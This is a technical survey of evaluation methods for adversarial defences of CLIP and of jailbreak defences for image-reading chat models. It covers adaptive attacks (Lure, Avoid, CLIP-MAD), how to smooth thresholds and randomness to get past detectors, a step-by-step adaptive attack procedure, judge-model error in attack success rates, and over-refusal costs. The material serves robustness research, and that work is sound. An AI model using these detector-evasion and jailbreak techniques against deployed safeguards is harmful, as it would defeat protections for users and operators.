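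Later papers' scores for TTC under AutoAttack at 4/255 differ even more than those under PGD. Jiang and colleagues measured 22.0% on sixteen datasets, and Kim and Um measured 8.4% on ten. Wang and colleagues divided their sixteen datasets into four groups and found between 0.0% and 0.6% in each. They tested on ViT-B/16, and their "AutoAttack" is only targeted APGD with 50 steps, whereas Kim and Um ran the standard version.

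In two of these papers, AutoAttack also lowers TTC's accuracy less than plain PGD does. PGD leaves it at 21.4% in the DOC paper's repeated runs and 6.8% in the MAC paper. One likely reason is the AutoAttack default described earlier, which leaves an image unaltered if the model already misclassifies it. CLIP misclassifies about four in ten clean images in the MAC paper's tests, so under an oblivious AutoAttack TTC receives many clean images and may classify some of them correctly. PGD usually alters every image. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD when it attacks the defended model directly, but it can lose that advantage when someone computes the attack on plain CLIP and passes the images to the defence.

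### Sampling error

An evaluation on some of the available images gives an estimate with a margin of error. For n randomly chosen images and a robust accuracy of p, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side. At 50% accuracy, this is 4.4 percentage points for 500 images, 3.1 for 1,000 and 1.0 for 10,000. The interval covers only the choice of images, not the strength of the attack.

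Evaluations of CLIP often use whole test sets. Kim and Um list sizes from 1,692 images for DTD to 50,889 for ImageNet-S, a set of sketches. Oxford Pets has 3,669 test images, so the 27-point gap on it is far too large to be sampling error.

Attacks on chat models take much longer, so the samples are smaller. The FARE evaluation used 500 attacked images per task. Wang and colleagues tested defences on LLaVA with only 100 photographs and scored each caption by how closely a language model judged it to match the original. Under one attack, BaP averaged 24.6 out of 100, TTC 23.8 and the undefended model 21.1. They report no margin of error. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 30, each average would have a margin of error of about six points. The defences may have been tested on the same photographs, which would make the comparison more precise, but a difference of 0.8 is still weak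 evidence that BaP is better than TTC.

Using the same images helps because most of the variation then cancels out. Suppose a paper and a rerun cover the same 1,000 images, and 30 are correct only in the paper and 20 only in the rerun. The difference is one point, and its 95% interval is about

1.96 · √(30 + 20) / 1,000 ≈ 1.4 points

on either side. With two independent samples of 1,000, the interval at 50% accuracy would be about 4.4 points.

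### Randomised defences and repeated runs

TTC draws new noise each time it classifies an image, so its score varies slightly between runs. Xing and colleagues ran it three times and report a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points on any dataset at 1/255, and 0.02 points for the average over all sixteen datasets.

Other defences vary much more. In the same table, test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), which combines CLIP's predictions on flipped and cropped copies of the image, averages 33.3% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. On Oxford Pets the standard deviation is 7.3 points, so a rerun could miss the published figure by ten points even if the code has no mistakes.

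TTE's scores on the sixteen datasets also seem to rise and fall together. If they varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would be about 1.1 points, not 4.0. Some random choice, perhaps the position of the crops, probably affects every dataset in a run. Only more runs with different seeds would reduce this variation, since testing more images wouldn't affect it.

Randomised defences also complicate the image-by-image rule. If a defence classifies an image correctly on 90% of its random draws, and four attacks on the image have no effect, the defence will get it right all four times only 66% of the time. Counting the other 34% as successful attacks would attribute errors to the attacks when they came from the defence's own randomness. A fairer test would classify each attacked image many times, average the results, and compare that average with the same average for the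 clean image.

In some published results, robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, which should be impossible. TTC scores 52.7% on clean PCAM images and 52.9% under attack, a difference small enough to come from the noise. The results on FGVC Aircraft, a set of 3,333 aircraft photographs, are harder to attribute to noise. With MAC on ViT-L/14, accuracy is 28.0% on clean images and 31.3% under attack, a difference of about 110 images. With BaP on ViT-B/16, the figures are 20.7% and 22.4%.

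Kim and Um take their result as a sign that MAC can substantially restore damaged images. By the same rule, though, the higher figure can't be an estimate of robustness. The attack may even have helped the defence, because PGD uses the correct label to compute its changes, and a defence that reverses those changes could push the image towards that label. A rerun that matches such a figure would still not give a valid estimate of robustness.

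### Shared checkpoints as a control

A fine-tuned checkpoint has fixed weights and adds no randomness, so if two teams test the same checkpoint and get different results, the difference must come from the attack, the data or the way the program runs. This makes the checkpoint a useful control for other comparisons.

Xing and colleagues trained their own versions of TeCoA, FARE and a related method, PMG-AFT, on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. These aren't the checkpoints the original developers released, so the scores can't confirm or contradict the figures in *Robust CLIP*. Xing and colleagues shared their fine-tuned models, and Jiang and colleagues appear to have used them. For the TeCoA model trained at 4/255, both groups report the same clean accuracy, to two decimal places, on all sixteen datasets.

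The robust averages for that model are 10.03% in the TTC paper and 10.15% in the DOC paper. For the PMG-AFT and FARE models trained at the same budget, the gaps are 0.25 and 0.11 points. All three averages are slightly higher in the DOC paper, so its attack may have been weaker, but not by much. TTC's own gap is larger, at 0.6 points, and some of it probably comes from how the two teams ran the defence, or from PCAM.

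The comparison also turned up a likely error in the DOC paper's PCAM results for the PMG-AFT model trained at 1/255. The DOC paper gives 12.87% for both clean and robust accuracy, but the TTC paper gives 50.03% for clean accuracy. Someone seems to have entered the robust figure twice, which lowers the model's average clean accuracy by 2.3 points. An outsider trying to reproduce that average could spend days looking for a fault in the code.

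Figures that match exactly may also be copies. Kim and Um state that they took the scores for all the other defences in one of their tables from the TTC paper. Copied scores are useful for comparison, but they don't count as another reproduction.

### A rule for agreement

The outsider should write down what will count as agreement before running anything, because a gap is easy to excuse once seen. The rule below suits a defence of CLIP tested on several datasets.

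1. Record the version of the code, the checkpoint's hash, the command, the test images and the exact figures to reproduce.
2. Measure the undefended model's clean accuracy. If it differs from the paper by more than 0.5 points on any dataset, find the cause before attacking that dataset.
3. Run the full evaluation five times with different seeds and average the results.
4. Count a dataset as reproduced if the difference between the two averages, in either direction, is no more than

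   1 + 2 · √(s₁²/m₁ + s₂²/m₂)

   percentage points, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs in the paper and the rerun, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of runs.
5. If the two evaluations used different random samples of images, add p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) · 100² under the square root.
6. Report the result for each dataset as well as the average, and list any setting that differed.

The one-point allowance for differences in hardware and software libraries is a judgement. If the paper reports that its defence beats another by less than two points, the allowance should be half that lead. Otherwise, the rule could accept a result that contradicts the paper's claim.

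The DOC paper's run of TTC at 4/255 passes the fourth step on fifteen of the sixteen datasets, if its table comes from a single run with the same spread as the original. It fails on PCAM, where it would also have failed the second step because undefended CLIP's clean accuracy differs by 0.9 points. The ViT-B/32 run by Wang and colleagues fails the second step on most datasets, including Caltech101, Stanford Cars and EuroSAT.

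## Testing the defence with an attack built against it

A rerun can match the published figure exactly even if the attack never faced the defence. Test-time defences for CLIP usually face an oblivious attack, computed on plain CLIP, whereas an adaptive attack targets the whole defended system. With f for plain CLIP, D for CLIP with the defence, L for the loss and y for the correct label, the two tests are:

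oblivious: choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), then test D on x + δ

adaptive: choose δ to maximise L(D(x + δ), y), then test D on x + δ

Only the adaptive attack looks for the defended system's worst case, so the oblivious figure may be far above the true robust accuracy.

### The oblivious attacker in papers on CLIP

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) state openly in *ReACT-CLIP* that they attacked frozen CLIP before applying any defence. They describe this as the established setting and list five earlier defences that used it: TTC, DOC, MAC, AOM and DefendCLIP. AOM moves an image's embedding towards, and often beyond, the average embedding of several noisy copies. DefendCLIP does the same, but only for images that look attacked.

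Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) followed the same protocol in *Beyond False Stability*. Their method is a gate that adds strong noise to an image, measures how far its embedding moves, and switches on an existing defence if the movement is large. They write that TTC, AOM and R-TPT (a defence that tunes the text prompt for each image) also used this protocol.

The TTC paper confirms this for TTC. Xing and colleagues also list adaptive attacks among the defence's limitations, and their supplement describes a way to attack TTC directly, but they report no results for that attack.

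Su and Balogh (2025) partly broke with the convention in *ATAC*. Their main results come from an oblivious attack, but they also ran adaptive attacks on their own defence and on TTC.

Adding more attacks doesn't solve the problem if they all target undefended CLIP. Malik, Aremu and colleagues also tested ReACT-CLIP with PGD-100, CW and AutoAttack. But ordinary PGD already defeats undefended CLIP almost completely, so a stronger attack on the same model can do little more damage.

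### The reasons for testing this way

Both teams argue that the setting is realistic, because attackers can download CLIP but may not know which defence a user has added. This is plausible for someone who posts altered images online without a particular system in mind, but less so for someone who targets one product and can study its answers. The code for ReACT-CLIP is public, so an attacker who suspects that a system uses this defence can use the code to prepare an attack against it.

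Even if the attacker knows nothing about the defence, the published figure covers only one of the attacks they could choose. Su and Balogh tried several attacks on plain CLIP and then applied ATAC. The table shows average accuracy (%) across six datasets at a budget of 4/255.

| Attack on plain CLIP | CLIP alone | CLIP with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD that stops as soon as CLIP is wrong | 0.0 | 54.1 |
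| PGD that moves the embedding as far as possible, without using the label | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

Targeting a specific wrong answer would cut ATAC's accuracy by more than half, even if the attacker knew nothing about the defence. Su and Balogh think ordinary PGD helps their defence because it pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class. ATAC can estimate that direction and reverse it, so the attacker gives the defence information about the correct label.

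The other reason is that using one protocol for every defence makes them easier to rank. The ranking is useful if readers understand that the attack images were prepared on undefended CLIP. An adaptive test could appear in an extra column without affecting that comparison. The usual tables also mix two kinds of test. ReACT-CLIP's main table includes adversarially fine-tuned encoders, whose accuracy falls to about 0.1% at 16/255. This drop suggests that the attack used the fine-tuned weights, while the defences in the neighbouring columns were tested on images made for a different model.

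Malik, Aremu and colleagues criticise earlier defences for relying on a fixed correction strength when the defender can't know the attacker's budget. They show that AOM's accuracy drops from 55.9% at a budget of 1/255 to 13.3% at 16/255. The same argument applies to the attack method, since a defender can't know that either.

Malik, Naseer and Khan give one more reason. They consider the assumption appropriate for their gate because the gate only detects attacks, and the defences behind it work on the original image. But the gate decides whether those defences run at all. An image whose embedding moves by 0.85 or less goes straight to plain CLIP, which scores 0.01% on their attacked images. The attacker therefore only needs an adversarial image that stays fairly stable under noise, for instance by maximising

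L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · max(0, τ(x + δ) − 0.85)

where τ is the movement and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises detection. Their experiments show that ordinary attacks produce large movements. They don't show that an attacker who tries to keep the movement small would fail, and Carlini and Wagner got past ten detectors of attacks on image classifiers in just this way.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

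Attacking the defended system directly requires gradients that pass through the defence. If the defence turns the image x into g(x) before CLIP classifies it, the chain rule gives

∇ₓ L = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_g L

where J_g(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g. Rounding makes J_g(x) zero almost everywhere, so the attacker gets no direction to follow. A random step gives a different direction each time. Other operations can produce derivatives that are too small for the computer to represent or that point the wrong way. All of these can cause gradient masking.

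Athalye and colleagues, in their 2018 study of image classifiers, listed signs that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many. The longer attack searches more of the budget and should normally win.
- A black-box attack, which uses only the model's answers or images made for another model, does better than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
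- Random changes within the budget fool the model where the gradient attack failed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.

Accuracy that never falls as the number of steps increases is another sign that the gradients may be useless.

The budget test is especially informative because it needs no new attack. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. Yet under PGD-100, ReACT-CLIP's average accuracy on nine datasets rises from 59.0% at 1/255 to 64.3% at 16/255. Malik, Aremu and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to distinguish from clean images, so the defence leaves some of them uncorrected. That probably explains the rise, but an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can still use the weak attack. CW at 1/255 lowers average accuracy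 on the same datasets to 56.4%, so true robust accuracy at 16/255 can't be higher than that, apart from small random variation between runs.

ATAC fails the same test by a much wider margin. When Su and Balogh raised the budget to 127.5/255, the defence's average accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.7%. True robust accuracy at that budget can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100, by the same grey-square argument that Carlini used against Sabre. ATAC's measured accuracy was 98.3% and 95.1%. Su and Balogh ran this test to check their idea that the attack leaks the label, and the result supports it. The result also shows how far accuracy measured with an oblivious attack can exceed the true value.

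Strictly speaking, neither case demonstrates gradient masking, because the attacks used sound gradients from the wrong model and never used the defence's own. An evaluator can tell from a warning sign that an attack has failed, but finding out why takes further work.

### Attacking through randomness and thresholds

Many test-time defences for CLIP add noise or take random crops, so the attacker averages the gradient over m random draws r₁ to r_m:

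∇ₓ E[L(D(x, r), y)] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(D(x, rⱼ), y)

Researchers call this Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of m, so 16 draws give an estimate four times as precise as one draw but take 16 times as much computation. The attacker has to draw from the same distribution as the defence. Kim and Um acknowledge that MAC depends on the image transformations it uses to generate its views, and an attacker can most easily get those details right from the code.

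Using EOT-PGD doesn't by itself make a test adaptive. Malik, Naseer and Khan list it among the attacks on their gated defences, and the average of clean and attacked accuracy for gated TTC falls only from 71.4% under PGD to 70.4%. But their stated protocol attacks plain CLIP, which has no randomness, so EOT-PGD averages identical gradients and gets the same gradient back. Unless they changed the protocol for this test, it wasn't adaptive.

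Thresholds cause a different problem. A defence that acts only when a score τ exceeds τ* contains a switch, and the switch has zero gradient on both sides. The attacker can replace it with a smooth curve while computing the attack:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−K · (τ − τ*)))

Su and Balogh used K = 40 for ATAC, whose threshold is 0.85. A score of 0.80 then gives g ≈ 0.12 and a score of 0.90 gives g ≈ 0.88, so the attack has a usable gradient near the threshold. Far from the threshold the curve is flat again, and g is below 0.0001 at a score of 0.60. An attacker can solve this by adding the score itself to the objective, which supplies a gradient everywhere.

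TTC adds a third difficulty because it runs a small attack of its own on every suspicious image. Xing and colleagues propose replacing that process with a single step:

D(x) ≈ f( x + n + η · ∇_δ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ), with the gradient taken at δ = n

Here n is the initial noise, η the step size and φ the image encoder. The attacker differentiates through this expression by computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes more memory and time but works in ordinary software. If the attacker's version keeps only the sign of the inner gradient, as PGD does, the derivative of the sign is zero and the software treats the counterattack as a fixed shift. This resembles BPDA, the workaround described earlier that replaces an awkward step with a simple one.

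These approximations belong only in the search for adversarial images. To measure accuracy, the evaluator runs the resulting images through the original defence, with its real threshold and its full number of steps.

### ATAC's attacks on itself and on TTC

ATAC makes five altered copies of an image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It compares their embeddings with the original's and averages the differences. If the differences point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.85, ATAC treats the image as attacked and shifts its embedding by seven times the average difference.

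ATAC's printed formulas subtract each copy's embedding from the original's and then add the result, which would move the embedding away from the copies. Since the copies are supposed to be closer to the true content of the image, the method seems to need the opposite sign. Without the code to check which sign the experiments used, an outsider who rebuilt ATAC from the formulas alone might attack a different defence from the one tested.

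Su and Balogh designed two adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the defence. They called the first "Lure". It encourages ATAC to correct the image and looks for a change that still produces a wrong answer after the correction. The second, "Avoid", tries to fool plain CLIP while keeping the differences scattered, so that ATAC leaves the image alone. With τ for the average cosine and f* for the softly corrected output, the objectives are:

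Lure: L(f*(x + δ), y) + λτ

Avoid: L(f(x + δ), y) − λτ

They built a matching pair of attacks for TTC but reversed the signs of the second term, because TTC acts when its score is low. All four attacks used ten steps of 1/255, a budget of 4/255 and λ = 1.

The table shows robust accuracy in percent. The averages are recalculated from the rows, because several of the printed averages don't match them.

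| Dataset | TTC, oblivious PGD | TTC, Lure | TTC, Avoid | ATAC, oblivious PGD | ATAC, Lure | ATAC, Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 86.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| Caltech256 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 90.9 | 15.8 | 47.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 24.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 87.5 | 10.8 | 45.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 4.2 | 18.3 |
| EuroSAT | 13.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 66.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
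| DTD | 11.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 76.1 | 3.3 | 15.4 |
| Average | 16.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 79.7 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

ATAC loses about nine-tenths of its measured accuracy under Lure, and its lead over TTC shrinks from 63 percentage points to under seven. The remaining 7.7%, which Su and Balogh describe as nontrivial robustness, is more accurately called an upper bound, because the attack was short and they mention no restarts. Counting an image as correct only if it survives both attacks might lower the figure further. A targeted version of Lure would be an obvious next attempt, because targeted attacks worked well against ATAC even without knowledge of the defence.

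Avoid was less effective than Lure against both defences. For ATAC, Su and Balogh say that Avoid's two aims conflict, because raising the loss for the correct class tends to make the differences line up, while escaping detection requires them to scatter. This is some evidence that a detector can make an attacker's work harder, although here the attacker could use Lure instead.

Every adaptive result is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests about 240 images per dataset. With that many images, an accuracy of 45.8% has a margin of error of about six points. The TTC comparison is also slightly uneven, because Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for TTC in the adaptive test but used 4/255 for the oblivious baseline. If they tested TTC with the smaller budget, some of its drop may come from weaker settings. Neither the sample size nor the budget difference could explain ATAC's fall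 from 79.7% to 7.7%.

Su and Balogh count the extra computing time an attacker needs as a further benefit of ATAC. Lure takes 0.65 seconds per image against ATAC and 0.15 against TTC, and Avoid takes 0.65 and 0.12. The difference is too small to deter an attacker, who could process 10,000 images in under two hours at 0.65 seconds each.

### The ICML 2026 re-evaluation

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined six recent test-time defences for CLIP. According to its abstract, all six failed under basic adaptive attacks, and their reported robustness was substantially overestimated.

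The abstract attributes the failures to the defences' shared assumption that some measurement differs between clean and attacked images. Each defence computes such a measurement and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's prediction. The paper introduces an attack strategy called CLIP-MAD ("Manipulating Assumed Difference"), which makes attacked images vary more so that the measurement no longer separates them from clean ones. CLIP-MAD avoids computing full gradients through the defence and can be combined with existing attacks. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a range of test-time defences.

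The abstract doesn't name the six defences, give the drop for each or mention whether their code was public, so it can't count as evidence against any particular one. TTC and ATAC both fit its description, and Su and Balogh's results for them agree with its conclusion. The same kind of assumption appears in newer work. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the features of attacked images become inconsistent as frequencies are filtered out. ReACT-CLIP also relies on such a measurement.

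If CLIP-MAD works as described, it weakens the argument that attackers won't know which defence they face. An attacker who expects a defence of this type could prepare for all such defences at once.

### Fine-tuned encoders under direct attack

An adversarially fine-tuned encoder adds no extra step at test time, so ordinary PGD on the released weights attacks the whole defence. The evaluator still has to choose a strong attack, but doesn't have to design one for each defence.

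These results show no sign of gradient masking in the fine-tuned encoders. In the TTC paper, TeCoA averages 26.5% accuracy under PGD at 1/255 and 26.1% under CW, PMG-AFT averages 28.8% and 27.6%, and FARE averages 20.0% and 20.9%. The two attacks use different losses, but their results differ by about a point or less. Accuracy also falls as the budget grows, as expected, and little robustness is left at the larger budgets. In the ReACT-CLIP comparison, TeCoA falls from 26.4% at 1/255 to 4.7% at 4/255, 0.4% at 8/255 and 0.1% at 16/255.

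Longer attacks haven't eliminated the robustness of the larger models. Malik, Naseer and Khan measured robust accuracy of 25.9% for FARE and 49.9% for a large ΔCLIP model on eight datasets. Their standard test is PGD-100 at 4/255. FARE's originally published average of 32.4% covers different datasets, so the lower 25.9% isn't evidence of a failed reproduction.

On the six datasets in the ATAC table, the comparison between the two families changes completely depending on the attack. The fine-tuned models are those Xing and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet.

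| Defence | Clean accuracy | Oblivious PGD | Attack on the full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 57.3 | 79.7 | 7.7 |
| PMG-AFT | 34.1 | not applicable | 7.6 |
| TeCoA | 32.5 | not applicable | 6.8 |

Under direct attack, ATAC leads the fine-tuning method PMG-AFT by 0.1 points, well within the margin of error, although it appears far more robust than fine-tuning in Su and Balogh's main table. ATAC also keeps much higher clean accuracy and needs no training, which may be reason enough to prefer it when a direct attack is unlikely.

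Results from combining the two families need the same caution. Xing and colleagues added TTC to FARE and raised its accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9%, but the attacker knew only about FARE. Croce and colleagues found that several test-time defences added nothing to robust image classifiers once the attack targeted both the classifier and the defence. A direct test is needed to show whether the same is true of FARE with TTC.

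### What released code contributes

Released code lets outsiders test a defence with an adaptive attack, but someone still has to design the attack. TTC's released evaluation uses attacks designed against CLIP without the counterattack, so rerunning it only reproduces the result for attacks that ignore the defence. Xing and colleagues described an adaptive attack on TTC in March 2025, and another team, Su and Balogh, published results from such attacks later that year.

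An outsider with working code can proceed as follows:

1. Reproduce the published oblivious result, to confirm that the defence is running correctly.
2. List every step between the image and the answer, and mark each one that is random, has a threshold or has no useful gradient.
3. Replace the marked steps with smooth versions for the attack only, and check that the smooth defence gives nearly the same answers as the original on clean images.
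4. Attack in both directions, once by trying to keep the defence switched off and once by trying to defeat it while it is on.
5. Increase the steps, restarts and random draws until accuracy stops falling, and try several losses, including targeted ones.
6. Test the images on the unmodified defence and combine the results image by image. For a random defence, average over repeated runs.
7. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches the level of guessing. If it doesn't, return to the second step.

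ReACT-CLIP would be convenient to test this way, since its code is public and most of its steps are smooth. It adds weak and strong noise to the image and computes r, the relative increase in how far the embedding moves. It then compares CLIP's class probabilities before and after a mild random alteration to get a second score, J. If r + J is at least 0.7, it averages the embeddings of ten copies of the image with noise at level 0.03 + 0.042r, then moves the image's embedding towards that average by twice the distance between them. Only the threshold blocks the gradient, and the curve described above can replace it. Even with ordinary PGD at 1/255, which doesn't target the threshold, 6.8% of attacked images score below it.

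The main requirement would be computing time. Each random draw needs about 14 passes through the image encoder, so 100 attack steps with ten draws per step would take about 14,000 passes per image. Su and Balogh timed undefended CLIP at 3.6 seconds per 1,000 images on one GPU. At that rate, the forward passes for a sample of 1,000 images would take about 14 hours, and computing the gradients would add perhaps another 28.

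## Checking defences against harmful answers from models that read images

A safeguard for a chat model should stop it from helping with dangerous requests, whether the danger lies in the text, the image or their combination. A jailbreak is an input that gets past such safeguards. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked requests that receive a harmful answer.

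Attack success rate is harder to check than robust accuracy. A classifier's answer can be compared with the correct label, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is harmful. There is also no agreed limit on the attacker like the pixel budget, since any text or picture might draw out a harmful answer. And a model that refuses every request is useless but has a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

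### The case that progress has become hard to measure

In the ICML position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that security problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate when researchers moved from classifiers to large language models. The co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many image-classifier defences. The paper concerns language models in general and has no experiments on VLMs.

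The first difficulty is defining a successful attack. Early studies searched answers for set phrases. Later ones used another language model to judge whether the answer was harmful, so the definition depends on the model chosen. Limits on the attacker are also hard to justify. A pixel budget makes sense for a classifier because an altered image of a cat should still look like a cat, but a chat model should never give certain answers, whatever the input.

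Attacks are harder to find in text because it consists of discrete units that an attacker can't adjust gradually. Gradients therefore help less, and people still find better attacks than programs do, so defenders can't simply run a strong automatic attack on each new defence. This applies only partly to VLMs, because an attacker can still use gradients on the image. But the attack then needs a loss function that represents the harmfulness of an answer, and no exact one exists.

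Rando and colleagues also discuss four opposing views. One is that the field has turned from artificial problems to real ones, which were always this hard. They don't reject this, but they recommend narrower, formal problems for research meant to advance scientific understanding. Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification, because no context requires a model to give instructions for explosives. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, some of which look innocent.

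Others think that combining several imperfect safeguards may reduce failures enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but say that outsiders can't rigorously test systems that are complex and secret. They also say that most models still give harmful answers under a determined attack, although newer models may be harder to attack on average than older ones.

Their evidence comes from examples in six research areas, and they did not measure how often defences fail. The examples do more to explain why progress is hard to confirm than to support the title's claim that there is none. Some tests of VLMs already use the kind of formal definition they ask for. Wang and colleagues, who trained ΔCLIP, tested whether an attacker could force LLaVA to output one exact text. This test doesn't require anyone to judge harm, but a model that passes it may still give harmful answers.

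### How a judge's errors change the score

Most studies use a judge model because people can't read every answer. If a is the true attack success rate, s the share of harmful answers the judge detects and b the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s·a + b·(1 − a)

Suppose the judge detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are harmful, the judge flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 18%. If a defence then halves the number of harmful answers to 50, the judge flags 45 of them and 95 harmless ones, which gives 14%. The measured rate has fallen by only about a fifth, and it would still be 10% if the defence prevented every harmful answer.

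Published error rates lead to similar distortions. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a test of text models on financial requests, compared its judge with the majority vote of three trained annotators. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, compared its judge with human labels on 500 answers. The table applies each judge's error rates to the same two true rates.

| Judge | Harmful answers detected | Harmless answers flagged | Measured at a true 10% | Measured at a true 5% | Apparent fall |
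|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 22% |
| *FinSafetyBench* | 91.5% | 4.2% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 34% |
| *SARSteer* | 98.4% | 13.7% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 19% |

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

a = (measured rate − b) / (s − b)

This works only if the rates also hold for the answers being tested. *SARSteer* concludes that its judge's false alarms make the defence look less effective than it is. That follows if the judge makes the same errors with and without the defence, but a defence changes how a model writes and may therefore change the judge's errors too.

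The error rates also depend on which answers people labelled. In *FinSafetyBench*, annotators labelled about as many flagged answers as unflagged ones. The published rates imply that roughly 96% of the flagged answers and 9% of the unflagged ones were harmful. With m for the share of answers flagged, p for the harmful share of those and q for the harmful share of the rest,

true rate = m·p + (1 − m)·q

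If the judge flagged only 10% of all answers and those two shares still held, the true rate of harmful answers would be about 17.6% (9.6% + 8.0%). The judge would have detected 55% of the harmful answers, not 91.5%. *FinSafetyBench* concludes that its judge may slightly underestimate attack success, but the underestimate could be large when the judge flags few answers.

### Recent measurements of judges

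*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested judges against 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open text models and used the StrongREJECT judge to pick out answers that looked harmful. People rated those answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than guessing. On unmodified harmful requests, one judge's accuracy was as low as 45% for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for answers from a larger Gemma model.

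These results look much worse than the 91% and 94% agreement in *SARSteer* and *FinSafetyBench*, probably in large part because of how the answers were selected. One judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, so the test left out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. It therefore measures accuracy on difficult answers rather than on a whole evaluation. Those answers still matter because false alarms among them raise the measured rate of harmful answers.

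According to the study's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. The text instead gives 22% as the share of harmless answers, but it also reports that ratings became less common as they rose from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.

False alarms raise an attack's measured success rate most when the attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent harmless answers would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful.

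That correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful answers the judge missed. It also requires measuring the judge's precision again for every defence. In the worked example, precision is 50% before the defence and 32% after it. Using 50% for both would give corrected rates of 9% and 7%, which would hide most of the improvement.

Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. On some types of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. But in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks on text models, two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rate they gave for the same two models.

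Altered images can also mislead judges that look at them. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested models that rate the quality or safety of images. Small changes to unsafe images, within a budget of 8/255, raised one judge's average safety score from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100. Images prepared on an open model raised GPT-5's quality scores by less than one point. These judges rated images, not chat answers, so the results don't give an error rate for tests of jailbreak defences, but they are a reason for caution when a judge sees the attacker's image along with the answer. A judge that reads only text avoids this risk, but may misunderstand an answer that makes sense only with the picture.

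### Refusals of harmless requests

A low attack success rate is useful only if the model still answers ordinary questions. Rando and colleagues point out that usefulness is hard to measure because people use chat models for many tasks. The share of harmless requests that a model refuses is one part of usefulness that is easier to measure. They cite OR-Bench, a benchmark made for this purpose.

Even a small increase in refusals can affect many people. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. A defence that lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 5% prevents 15 harmful answers. If it also makes the model refuse another 2% of harmless requests, it blocks about 2,000 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the 15 harmful answers would have been.

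A fair test would include everyday questions, harmless questions that mention dangerous subjects, and harmless requests in the same format as the attacks. Without the last group, a filter that rejects every unusual-looking image could appear very accurate. The tester should also run the undefended model on the same requests, since it will refuse some of them too. Even with no refusals in a sample of 300, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 1%.

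### Fifteen defences under one protocol

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, compared 15 defences for chat models that read images. GPT-4o wrote most of the harmful requests, which cover 50 categories of risk, and an image generator made matching pictures. The benchmark scores each answer on three scales:

- harmfulness, from 1 to 10
- how fully it does what the user asked, from 1 to 5
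- level of detail, from 1 to 5

An attack counts as successful only if all three scores are at least 3. Another team could count short harmful answers as successes and get a higher attack success rate from the same answers.

Thirteen of the defences work outside the model, by checking or changing the input or by checking the output. Jia and colleagues tested these on GPT-4o with four published attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

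| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 |
| AdaShield-S | 9.1 | 1.3 | 37.9 | 1.4 |
| Uniguard | 3.5 | 6.3 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| DPS | 10.5 | 3.1 | 42.1 | 5.0 |
| JailGuard | 3.1 | 9.1 | 56.1 | 10.1 |
| ECSO | 13.2 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 5.7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 19.1 | 8.5 | 55.6 | 3.0 |
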